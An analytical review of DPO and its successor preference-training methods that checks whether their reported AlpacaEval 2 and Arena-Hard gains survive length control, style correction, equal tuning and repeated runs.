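Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. That isn't true in Mistral Instruct, where the raw rate is 34.8% and the length-controlled rate is 32.1%. It is also weak evidence elsewhere, because length control would raise the win rate of almost any model with answers shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. A better test is whether SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks under length control.

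The last row of the next table uses results published in January 2026 and collected by Wizwand. The row above it comes from Meng and colleagues' second round of training, which used a stronger reward model.

| Setup | SimPO's length compared with DPO's | Raw lead (points) | LC lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | +26% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | +21% | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 Base | +13% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
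| Llama 3 Instruct | −3% | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, second round | −11% | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 2026 | −10% | 10.2 | 16.0 |

Longer answers account for between a fifth and almost half of SimPO's raw lead in the first three setups. In the three Llama 3 Instruct comparisons, SimPO wrote shorter answers than DPO, so length control increased its lead. Length therefore doesn't explain most of SimPO's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 in any of these comparisons. (The 16-point lead in the last row is doubtful for another reason, since DPO's score there was unusually low.)

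It is hard to predict which method will produce longer answers. In Mistral Base, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's. The correlation between answer length and average log-probability per token might have suggested the opposite, since it was higher in the DPO model (0.59) than in the SimPO model (0.34). Removing length normalization from SimPO made its AlpacaEval 2 answers 26% longer in Mistral Base but 6% shorter in Mistral Instruct.

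SimPO's gains on Arena-Hard are more suspect because Meng and colleagues had no length correction for that benchmark. They state that SimPO's answers there were only about 5% longer than DPO's, but their own measurements vary much more than that.

| Setup | SimPO's length compared with DPO's on Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base | +25% | 7.5 |
| Mistral Base | +11% | 6.2 |
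| Mistral Instruct | +4% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | −5% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, second round | −13% | 1.3 |

SimPO's largest lead over DPO, the 7.5 points quoted in the paper's abstract, comes from the setup in which SimPO added the most text, and the lead shrinks as the length difference shrinks. The five setups don't prove that length caused this pattern, because their starting models also differ. In one setup, SimPO still led by 1.3 points with answers 13% shorter than DPO's, so it may have a small advantage there that length doesn't explain. But the 7.5-point lead is poor evidence that SimPO's answers are better by that much.

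### Rankings that change under length control

CPO is the clearest case of a gain that disappears under length control. In Mistral Instruct, it leads DPO on raw scores but trails it once length is controlled, and its answers were 79% longer than DPO's. Its answers were also 57% longer on Arena-Hard, where its lead has not been corrected for length.

R-DPO shows the opposite pattern, as expected from a method designed to shorten answers. Its raw win rate was within 0.4 points of DPO's in three setups and 1.1 points lower in Llama 3 Base. In Mistral Base, its answers were 10% shorter than DPO's, and length control increased its lead from 0.3 points to 2.3. R-DPO's advantage thus depends on valuing brevity, and a user who doesn't mind longer answers would see almost no difference.

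KTO and IPO did not beat DPO in these experiments even before correcting for length, so there was no gain to attribute to longer answers. In Mistral Base, KTO's raw score understated its performance because its answers were short, and the correction reduced its deficit from 3.4 points to 2.0. In Llama 3 Instruct, where KTO and DPO produced answers of similar length, KTO's deficit grew slightly after the correction, from 6.1 points to 7.2.

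ORPO's results against DPO vary between experiments. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in both stages, the ranking depended on whether win rate was corrected for length. DPO led on raw win rate, 20.0% to 17.8%, but ORPO led on length-controlled win rate, 24.1% to 23.4%. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance. DPO also led on Arena-Hard, 17.5% to 15.3%, again without a length correction.

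In their main 8B experiment, which used a different SFT dataset and tuned ORPO's β, length control instead reduced ORPO's lead over DPO, from 4.9 raw points to 1.4 LC points. The correction therefore attributes about 70% of the raw lead to length. Only the raw lead is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, so a paper that reported only raw win rates could have claimed a significant improvement over DPO. Since length control helped ORPO in one experiment and hurt it in the other, ORPO's effect on answer length probably depends more on the starting model and settings than on the loss.

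Length control also reversed the order of IPO and SimPO on Mistral 7B. SimPO led by about 1.5 points on the raw win rate but trailed by about as much after the correction, which suggests that it wrote longer answers than IPO. Length may therefore explain some of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over IPO on Arena-Hard, which seemed too large to attribute to SimPO's wider search.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods also shrinks under length control. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average raw win rate of the pairwise methods (IPO and SimPO) was 6.3 points above that of the pointwise methods (NCA and Cal-DPO), and length control reduced the gap to 4.7 points. On Mistral, the gap fell from 4.5 points to 1.8. Length explains about a quarter of the difference between these methods on Llama and more than half of it on Mistral.

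Longer answers can't explain some of the newer gains. In the January 2026 results, adding GANPO to SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct raised the raw win rate by 2.0 points and the LC win rate by 2.2, while the average length changed by only two characters. Adding it to DPO raised them by 1.3 and 1.5 points, again with almost no change in length. However, all of these gains are small enough to be due to chance unless a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows otherwise.

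## Can length control itself mislead?

Length control put CPO below DPO and removed about 70% of ORPO's lead in one experiment. Both results depend on a regression that can remove too little or too much of length's effect and does not adjust for any other surface feature of an answer.

### The score still moves with length

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, then varied only the limit in the prompt, keeping the model's weights fixed. Its LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, a spread almost as wide as SimPO's largest LC lead over DPO.

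Some of the range may reflect real quality, because a tight limit forces a model to leave out useful content. The range also overstates what a developer could gain. The same model scored 26.5% with no limit in the prompt, so the best limit would have added about 2.5 points, which is still more than some variants' LC leads over DPO. A developer might also get such a gain unintentionally, because keeping the training run with the best LC score partly selects for a favorable answer length.

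Human votes show a similar pattern under a different correction. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chat assistant, and people compared the assistants' answers without knowing which was which. The ratings were corrected with Chatbot Arena's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. Median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the uncorrected ratings and 0.72 with the corrected ones. After further training, one assistant's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its corrected rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model to 35 points behind. Answers of 61 tokens were probably too short for many questions, so much of that gain may be deserved.

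Yuan and colleagues argue that correcting for length after the fact doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that many prompts don't indicate how long the answer should be, so nobody can say whether an answer is too long. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, therefore states a word limit in each of 802 prompts. To set each limit, they collected answers from three strong models and used the length of the shortest answer, which also serves as the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically, so no model can win by writing more than the baseline. A judge compares the remaining answers with the baseline.

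The resulting score mixes the quality of the answers with whether they stay within the limit. The next table shows Llama 2 70B after three kinds of preference training. LIFT-DPO, which Yuan and colleagues propose, is DPO with extra preference pairs whose prompts contain word limits. If only the chosen answer in a pair breaks the limit, LIFT-DPO swaps the chosen and rejected labels. The last column is each win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

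| Training | Over the limit (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate within the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8 | 4.6 | 13.5 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.1) | 45.0 | 7.7 | 14.0 |
| LIFT-DPO | 7.1 | 13.6 | 14.6 |

LIFT-DPO's win rate is three times DPO's, but almost all of the difference comes from staying within the length limit. AlpacaEval-LI suits users who state how much they want to read, but it is less useful for showing which loss function produces better content unless papers also report the win rate for responses within the limit.

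### When a better answer needs more words

Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's and win 30% of comparisons. Its developers then teach it to include steps it used to leave out. Half of the prompts never needed those steps, so the answers to them stay the same and still win 30%. On the other half, the answers become longer and win 60%. The raw win rate rises from 30% to 45%.

If the instruction terms are zero, the regression can fit these results perfectly with a model term of −0.85 and a length term of 1.25 on the longer answers, since σ(−0.85) is 30% and σ(0.40) is 60%. Setting the length term to zero gives an LC win rate of 30%, and the whole improvement disappears. (The penalty on the length coefficient would preserve a little of it.)

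A model that padded half of its answers with filler could produce exactly the same lengths and verdicts if the judge favored the padded answers. In that case, 30% would be the right score. The regression doesn't account for what the extra words contain, so it gives both models the same score.

Dubois and colleagues assume that length should be controlled for. They call it an "undesirable mediator", and they list among their limitations the simplifying assumption that users want to compare answers as if they had the same length. Their best defense is that models on the leaderboard exploited the judge's bias in ways that human raters probably would not have rewarded. Length may be a fair sign of effort as long as developers aren't training models to write longer answers.

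Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges reward long answers mainly for the information they contain. Three copies of GPT-4 Turbo's answer pasted in a row lost to a single copy more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. The judge can therefore detect crude padding, but the fluent padding that preference training might produce is harder to detect.

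They also compared LC scores with human votes. GPT-4 Turbo answered AlpacaEval's prompts under three different instructions, and people compared these answers with its ordinary ones. In a second test, people compared them with GPT-4 Turbo answers of similar length. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Instruction | Human votes, ordinary baseline | Raw | LC | Human votes, length-matched baseline |
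|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled (LC) win rate is a poor guide to human preference. Against the ordinary baseline, it differs from the human result by 7 to 24 points, while the raw win rate differs by 3 to 5. But the LC win rate estimates the result at equal length, so the length-matched votes are the fairer test. On those votes, the LC win rate is closer than the raw win rate in all three rows, with errors of 2 to 10 points compared with 10 to 14.

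The LC score's largest error is in the last row, where it rates the detailed, relevant and logical answers no better than ordinary ones, although people preferred them 59% of the time even at similar length. The invented example predicts this kind of undercounting. The test is small, covering one model with three instructions, and the length-matched baseline may be somewhat weak because GPT-4 Turbo wrote it to fit a word range. Even so, the test resembles a comparison of DPO variants more closely than a ranking of 38 very different models does.

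The same method gives a second estimate of how much DPO gains from length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%. Matching the baseline's length reduced DPO's gain from 4.7 to 3.2 points at 7B and from 8.3 to 7.0 at 70B. In log-odds, the reduction is between a third and almost a half, whereas the LC regression removed at most 14% of DPO's gain in the experiments by Meng and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the share of a gain due to length may depend on the correction as well as on the model.

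Correcting for style can hide a preference that matters to someone choosing a model to use, as Huang and colleagues' votes show. With style control, NVIDIA's chat model and the best agent-trained model were rated about the same, at 1,054 and 1,061. But in 65 direct comparisons, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the other model 18 times. Some of these comparisons used web search, which the ratings exclude. Both results can be right, because the corrected ratings estimate which model would win if the answers had the same style, while the votes record which answers people preferred as written.

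Researchers can also be too quick to blame length control for a disappointing LC score. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a low AlpacaEval 2 score for a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences, and suggests length control as the likely cause because the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than a rival's. The correction could have removed credit for length alone or credit for useful content. Comparing the two models on prompts where their answers had similar lengths would help show which.

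### Lists, bold text and tone

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, isolated the effect of formatting. They took answers with a given feature, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. In 200 pairs per feature, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with an affirmative tone 88.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. The two versions hardly differ in length, so a length correction would barely change these preferences.

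DPO can teach a model to use more bold text and lists through its training pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a reward model's training data, used the reward model to label Llama 3 8B Instruct's own answers, and ran DPO on the labeled answers. After DPO, Llama still used more of both than before. A variant that fits the labels more closely than DPO could therefore gain LC points by adding formatting, without changing content or length.

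Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked Arena-Hard judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across the models they tested, the overall rating correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style drives the overall rating, because a judge that favors an answer may rate it highly on every criterion.

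Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. Putting one important factual error into every answer lowered a DPO-trained model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Few people would want a sarcastic assistant, but a false answer is usually worse than a sarcastic one. Compressing the answers lowered the score by 63%, but the benchmark had no length correction, so part of that loss may be ordinary length bias.

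Newer evidence suggests that people share some of these tastes. In the votes that Huang and colleagues collected, list items helped an answer even after the regression accounted for its length. An advantage of one standard deviation in list items would raise an answer's win rate from 50% to 57% in the first round of voting and to 55% in the second. Bold text had a similar effect in the first round and none in the second. Zhang and colleagues also found that human voters liked bold text and lists, though less than GPT-4 did, and that only GPT-4 favored emojis and links.

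Chatbot Arena adds formatting to the regression, and the same method works for any feature a program can count. Tone is harder to count, and researchers can only control for features they have thought of. Correcting for formatting also has the same problem as correcting for length. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and the correction would remove that benefit from the score too.

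### Outright gaming

Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, obtained an LC win rate of 86.5% with a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. A high LC score from an unknown source therefore does not prove quality. The result matters less for comparisons between DPO and its variants, because changing the loss function is very unlikely to produce such an answer by accident, and anyone who read a few outputs would notice it.

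### When an LC gain is good evidence

A length-controlled gain is most convincing when the variant and DPO start from the same model and write answers of similar length and formatting. Errors in the length correction then largely cancel, so a lead larger than the noise probably reflects content that the judge prefers.

When the lengths differ, a second length correction is an easy check on the first. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) retests published AlpacaEval claims with two corrections. One keeps only the prompts where the model's answer is within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other applies a logistic adjustment for length. One Qwen model beat a larger one under both corrections with all three judges, even though it wrote longer answers, so length is an unlikely explanation for its win. The judge Claude Haiku preferred Gemini Flash-Lite to Gemini Flash on the length-matched prompts,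 but the logistic adjustment reversed that preference. A length-controlled lead that depends on the choice of correction is weak evidence that either model is better.

Claims about accuracy, knowledge or reasoning need tasks with checkable answers, even when researchers control carefully for length. Feuer and colleagues compared three SFT models before and after DPO. The table shows the change in points, and only the Arena-Hard column depends on a judge's preferences.

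| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judged score rose and world knowledge fell every time. The changes in instruction following were smaller than the uncertainty of about 3.5 points on each score. Feuer and colleagues report that some variants, notably ORPO, did better than DPO in this experiment, but none improved on the SFT model in every category.

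Checkable tasks can't replace judged chat benchmarks either. Across Huang and colleagues' ten models, the rank correlation with uncorrected human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and 0.85 for Arena-Hard. It was only 0.10 for AIME 2026, a math competition, and the model with the best AIME score came eighth in the human ratings. A variant that beats DPO on LC win rate but trails it on math may well be better for everyday chat but worse for homework help.

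## Which advantages survive both corrections?

Longer answers can't explain SimPO's length-controlled (LC) lead over DPO on Llama 3 Instruct, because SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's there. In experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, SimPO and LN-DPO, the length-normalized version of DPO, also produced shorter answers than DPO and scored at least as well. Length normalization is therefore the most promising candidate for a real improvement, and two other groups have compared it with DPO.

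### Length normalization in Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested LN-DPO, DPO and SimPO while developing *Tülu 3*, a family of open chat models. They trained an early version of their SFT model on UltraFeedback and averaged its scores over twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math, coding, instruction following and safety. Only one of these is AlpacaEval 2, so a judge's preference for long answers can barely affect the average.

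| Method | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 52.9 |
| LN-DPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| LN-DPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| LN-DPO | 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
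| LN-DPO | 5 | $10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

LN-DPO was the only method to beat the SFT model, and Lambert and colleagues adopted it for their final recipe. Its best score is 2.1 points above DPO's. However, they list six runs for LN-DPO and one for DPO, because they tuned LN-DPO further once it looked promising. Four of the LN-DPO runs used DPO's learning rate and number of epochs. Those four averaged 52.8, and the best beat DPO by only half a point. Most of LN-DPO's lead came from stopping after one epoch, which raised its score at β = 5 from 53.4 to 57.3. Lambert and colleagues list no one-epoch run for DPO.

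The two methods' values of β were also far apart. If both answers in a pair have $n$ tokens, LN-DPO with a given β is identical to DPO with β/n. For answers of 200 tokens, LN-DPO's best β of 5 corresponds to 0.025 in DPO, while DPO's β of 0.1 corresponds to 20 in LN-DPO, higher than any value in the table. A fairer test would include DPO with a β near 0.025, trained for one epoch. Without that run, nobody can tell how much of the 2.1 points comes from length normalization rather than from a better β and shorter training.

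SimPO scored lower than the SFT model in both runs, even though the second used the β and γ that Meng and colleagues chose for their second round on Llama 3 Instruct. Two runs at one learning rate are too few to judge a method. But most of this average comes from tasks with checkable answers, so the result fits the earlier finding that SimPO can lose math accuracy at settings that work well for chat.

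### What RainbowPO credits to each change

Zhao and colleagues tested length normalization alongside six other changes that DPO's successors had introduced, then combined three of these changes in a method called RainbowPO. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers, ranked by a reward model, and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

RainbowPO's first ingredient is length normalization. Its second is a compromise between LN-DPO and SimPO, which blends the margin that LN-DPO takes from the reference model, $\gamma_{w,l}$, with SimPO's constant γ:

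$$m=\alpha\,\gamma_{w,l}+(1-\alpha)\,\gamma$$

Setting α to 1 gives LN-DPO, and setting it to 0 gives SimPO. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.25. In the running example, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the margin is 0.25 × (−0.41) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.65. The gradient factor σ(−z) is then 0.70, between LN-DPO's 0.45 and SimPO's 0.77.

The third ingredient, contextual scaling, multiplies the value inside σ by a different factor for each pair. The factor is larger when the reference model's next-token predictions for the two answers are confident and smaller when they are uncertain.

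The next table shows each change's effect, in points, on the LC win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The last column shows how much the complete method lost when Zhao and colleagues removed that change.

| Change | Added to DPO | Added to LN-DPO | Loss when removed from RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.4 | – | 6.0 |
| Blended margin | −1.7 | +3.2 | 1.1 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +1.7 | 3.1 |
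| Constant margin | −0.2 | −1.5 | – |
| IPO's squared loss | −2.4 | – | – |
| Resampled training answers | +1.0 | −1.1 | – |
| Added SFT loss | – | −4.4 | – |

Length normalization is the only change in the table that helped in every test. The value of the others depends on what they are combined with. The blended margin lowered DPO's score but raised LN-DPO's, so testing it in one of these settings would not have predicted its effect in the other. Its benefit also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, removing the blended margin from RainbowPO raised the LC win rate from 63.9% to 64.6%.

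Length normalization barely changed DPO's raw win rate, which went from 42.3% to 42.4% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The answers became 10% shorter, so the 2.4-point gain in LC win rate reflects shorter answers that the judge preferred about as often as before. Ahrabian and colleagues found a similar result with a different model, dataset and scoring method. Shorter answers at about the same judged quality are therefore the best-supported benefit of length normalization.

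The size of the gain is less certain. Zhao and colleagues say they kept the learning rate fixed when they added length normalization, but they list $10^{-6}$ for LN-DPO and $3\times10^{-7}$ for DPO. The higher learning rate may have contributed to the 2.4-point gain.

RainbowPO's complete score was 51.7%, compared with 43.7% for DPO after further tuning. This 8-point lead is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, and length bias can't explain it either, because RainbowPO's answers were 18% shorter. RainbowPO's 3.3-point lead over SimPO could easily be luck if scores varied by 2 points between seeds, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

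The search also favored RainbowPO. Zhao and colleagues added one change at a time, tuned its coefficient and kept the best value before moving on. Since SimPO and LN-DPO are special cases of the blended loss, a search over α that includes 0 and 1 can't do worse than either method on the scores used to choose α. Zhao and colleagues don't mention separate validation prompts, and they say they chose a setting for the resampling method by its benchmark performance.

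Some of the 8 points may therefore come from tuning. Changing only the number of warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, moved DPO from 41.9% to 43.7%. Meng and colleagues' DPO model had scored 48.2% from the same starting model, with training pairs built in a similar way. The gap between this score and the other DPO results is larger than RainbowPO's lead over SimPO, though different sampling settings may account for part of it.

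### SimPO against DPO with more training

Meng and colleagues trained every method for one epoch. Zhao and colleagues compared SimPO and DPO after one epoch and again after three, with some further tuning for the second comparison. The table shows SimPO's lead over DPO in points.

| Epochs | Judge | Raw lead | LC lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Llama 3 70B | 0.2 | 6.5 |
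| 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | Llama 3 70B | −1.7 | 0.8 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO's LC win rate was 48.0% after one epoch and 48.4% after three, while DPO's rose from 38.0% to 43.7%. The extra training cut SimPO's lead by about half, so limiting both methods to one epoch penalized DPO in this experiment. SimPO still has the advantage of coming within 0.4 points of its three-epoch score with a third of the training.

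SimPO's remaining lead after three epochs depends on length. Its answers were 19% shorter than DPO's, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred them only slightly more often before the length correction. Llama 3 70B preferred DPO's answers before the correction and SimPO's by less than a point after it, so the 4.8-point lead under GPT-4 Turbo is hard to attribute to better content. SimPO does keep an advantage for users who want brief answers.

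Zhao and colleagues describe separate tuning searches for DPO and IPO, and DPO did better. Their other baselines are harder to trust. ORPO scored 22.9% after one epoch, the same as the model before any preference training.

### Data, reward models and fresh answers

Changing the training data can matter more than changing the algorithm. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, varied one part of preference training at a time, and measured the result on eleven benchmarks in six categories. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

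| What changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPO's preference data, worst to best of 14 datasets | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| The same range without two Chatbot Arena datasets | 56.2 to 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback labels, from overall ratings to averaged ratings of separate qualities | 60.3 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on UltraFeedback | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| PPO's reward model, from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 to 62.8 |
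| More math and coding prompts for PPO | 62.8 to 62.4 |

The Chatbot Arena datasets lowered the average mainly through safety, where one of them reduced the score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without them, the range across datasets is still almost 5 points. PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. Ivison and colleagues raised DPO's score by as much just by computing UltraFeedback's labels differently.

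A better reward model also helped less than expected. When the 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, scores on tasks with written answers rose by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller reward model. After PPO training, the gain was only 0.6 points on the overall average, mostly from math.

Ivison and colleagues did not test DPO's variants because earlier comparisons had found that the variants largely performed alike. Their results therefore show that data matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO, but only suggest that data also matter more than the choice between DPO and its successors.

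Tülu 3 supports the same conclusion. Lambert and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with a mixture of preference datasets and gained 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. The choice of model to label the pairs mattered less, with a range of 0.7 points across five models. Making more pairs from the same prompts didn't help, since about 383,000 pairs worked no better than 64,000.

Comparisons of data can suffer from unequal tuning too. At 70B, Lambert and colleagues tried two mixtures at two learning rates:

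| Learning rate | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The first mixture beats the second by 1.6 points at the higher learning rate and loses by 3.2 at the lower one. Using the same learning rate for both to make the comparison fair could therefore favor either dataset, depending on the rate chosen.

Iterative DPO, a form of online DPO, changes when the answers are written. It splits the prompts into batches and has the current model write new answers for each batch, which a reward model then ranks. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes another variant, compares iterative DPO with standard DPO on seven starting models. Iterative DPO had the higher LC win rate on four, and the difference ranged from −1.1 to +7.0 points, with an average of 2.3. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard for all seven, though by only 0.1 points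 for one. Lambert and colleagues found a related benefit from including the SFT model's own answers in the preference data, rather than only other models' answers. Fresh answers look like a real improvement for some models, but they require a reward model or another source of labels during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

### Checking recent claims

Claims of a better loss continue to appear, and four checks help in judging them. Researchers should tune the new method and DPO equally thoroughly, choose settings on data other than the test benchmark, train each method more than once, and control for length when a judge does the scoring.

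MaPPO and controlled DPO (cDPO) are two recent variants. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proposed cDPO. The table also includes the corrected reruns from Li's 2026 math experiment, in which IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points.

| Claimed gain over DPO | Equal search | Held-out selection | Repeated training | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
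| LN-DPO in Tülu 3 | No, six runs to one | No | No | Barely needed |
| RainbowPO | No | No | No | Yes |
| MaPPO | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated | On AlpacaEval 2 only |
| cDPO | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, three seeds | No |
| IPO in Li's reruns | No tuning of either | Not applicable | Yes, three seeds | Not needed |

None of these gains passes all four checks. Li's result comes closest, but Li tuned neither method and tested them on a single set of math problems.

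#### MaPPO

MaPPO changes how strongly DPO pushes down the rejected answer. In the notation used for DPO, the value inside σ becomes

$$z=\beta(\Delta_w-\delta\,\Delta_l)$$

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. When δ is 1, the loss is DPO's. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a dissertation with a chapter on MaPPO, illustrates the reason with a pair of good answers that score 0.95 and 0.91. DPO treats the second as a bad answer and pushes it down as hard as it pushes the first one up. If δ is the gap of 0.04, MaPPO's downward push is only 4% as strong.

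The next table shows LC win rates in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Iterative DPO | DPO with MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.4 | 18.2 | 17.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.1 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.1 | 39.8 | 45.1 | 44.9 |
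| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35.3 | 46.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

MaPPO improved on DPO for all seven models, by more than 5 points for six of them. Those six gains are length-controlled and too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. For three models, though, iterative DPO did about as well as MaPPO without any change to the loss. Adding MaPPO to iterative DPO raised the scores further, so the two improvements may be partly separate.

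Weak baselines could account for some of the gains. MaPPO's two largest gains were on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the models that DPO had improved least, by 2.9 and 1.3 points. The Llama scores are also unusually low. Zhao and colleagues measured 22.9% for the same Llama model before training, more than twice the MaPPO paper's figure, which suggests that the model was prompted or sampled differently.

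*MaPPO* argues that its method needs no extra tuning because it adds no hyperparameter. But its best β and learning rate may differ from DPO's, and the main text describes neither a hyperparameter search for DPO nor repeated training runs. MaPPO also uses the gap between the reward model's scores, which DPO does not use. ODPO, an earlier DPO variant, uses that gap to set a margin, so it would be a more informative baseline than DPO.

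The evidence that MaPPO improves other variants is mixed. On Qwen 2.5 7B, MaPPO added 1.1 points to IPO's LC win rate and 0.8 to CPO's, both small enough to be noise. It raised SimPO's by 7.6 points to 32.8%, about level with plain DPO, but SimPO alone had scored 25.2%, below the untrained model's 27.0%. SimPO alone also raised the Arena-Hard score from 42.9% to 64.2%. Much longer answers could explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, because Arena-Hard had no length correction, though a change in formatting might also contribute.

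#### Controlled DPO

Each DPO update raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Wang and colleagues studied these two effects separately. They collected the final model's answers to new prompts, then calculated whether each half of the update would have made those answers more or less likely at earlier checkpoints. On prompts from a different dataset, raising the probability of chosen answers moved the model toward its final behavior early in training, and lowering that of rejected ones did so later.

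Their variant, cDPO, follows that pattern:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=2(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{+}+2\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

$\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the part of DPO's loss that raises the probability of chosen answers, and $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ is the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 between two preset points in training. A constant λ of 0.5 would give ordinary DPO.

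Wang and colleagues selected settings and checkpoints on held-out data and trained each method with three seeds, which protects against lucky results better than is usual in papers on DPO variants. cDPO had a higher average win rate than DPO on all three models they tried (Pythia 2.8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3 8B).

In a separate experiment, however, removing either $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ early in training or $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ late in training lowered the win rate. A schedule that runs fully from 0 to 1 makes both changes, although it also doubles the weight of the part that remains. Whether cDPO helps may therefore depend on where the transition starts and ends, two settings that DPO doesn't have.

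DPO may have underperformed because its β was set too high. Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for all three models. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who also used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training, found that 0.003 worked best for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. A β about 30 times higher keeps the model much closer to its reference, so a change that pushes harder in either direction could help just by letting the model move further from that reference.

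The comparison also does not control for length. GPT-5.5 compared each model's answers with those of its SFT model, and the reported score is the raw win rate. Models trained on UltraChat tend to write short answers, so preference training can lengthen them a lot. If cDPO lengthens answers more than DPO does, the judge's bias toward longer answers could produce some or all of the gain. Wang and colleagues could check this without new training by comparing answer lengths and applying a length correction to their existing judgments, whereas testing DPO at a smaller β would take new runs.
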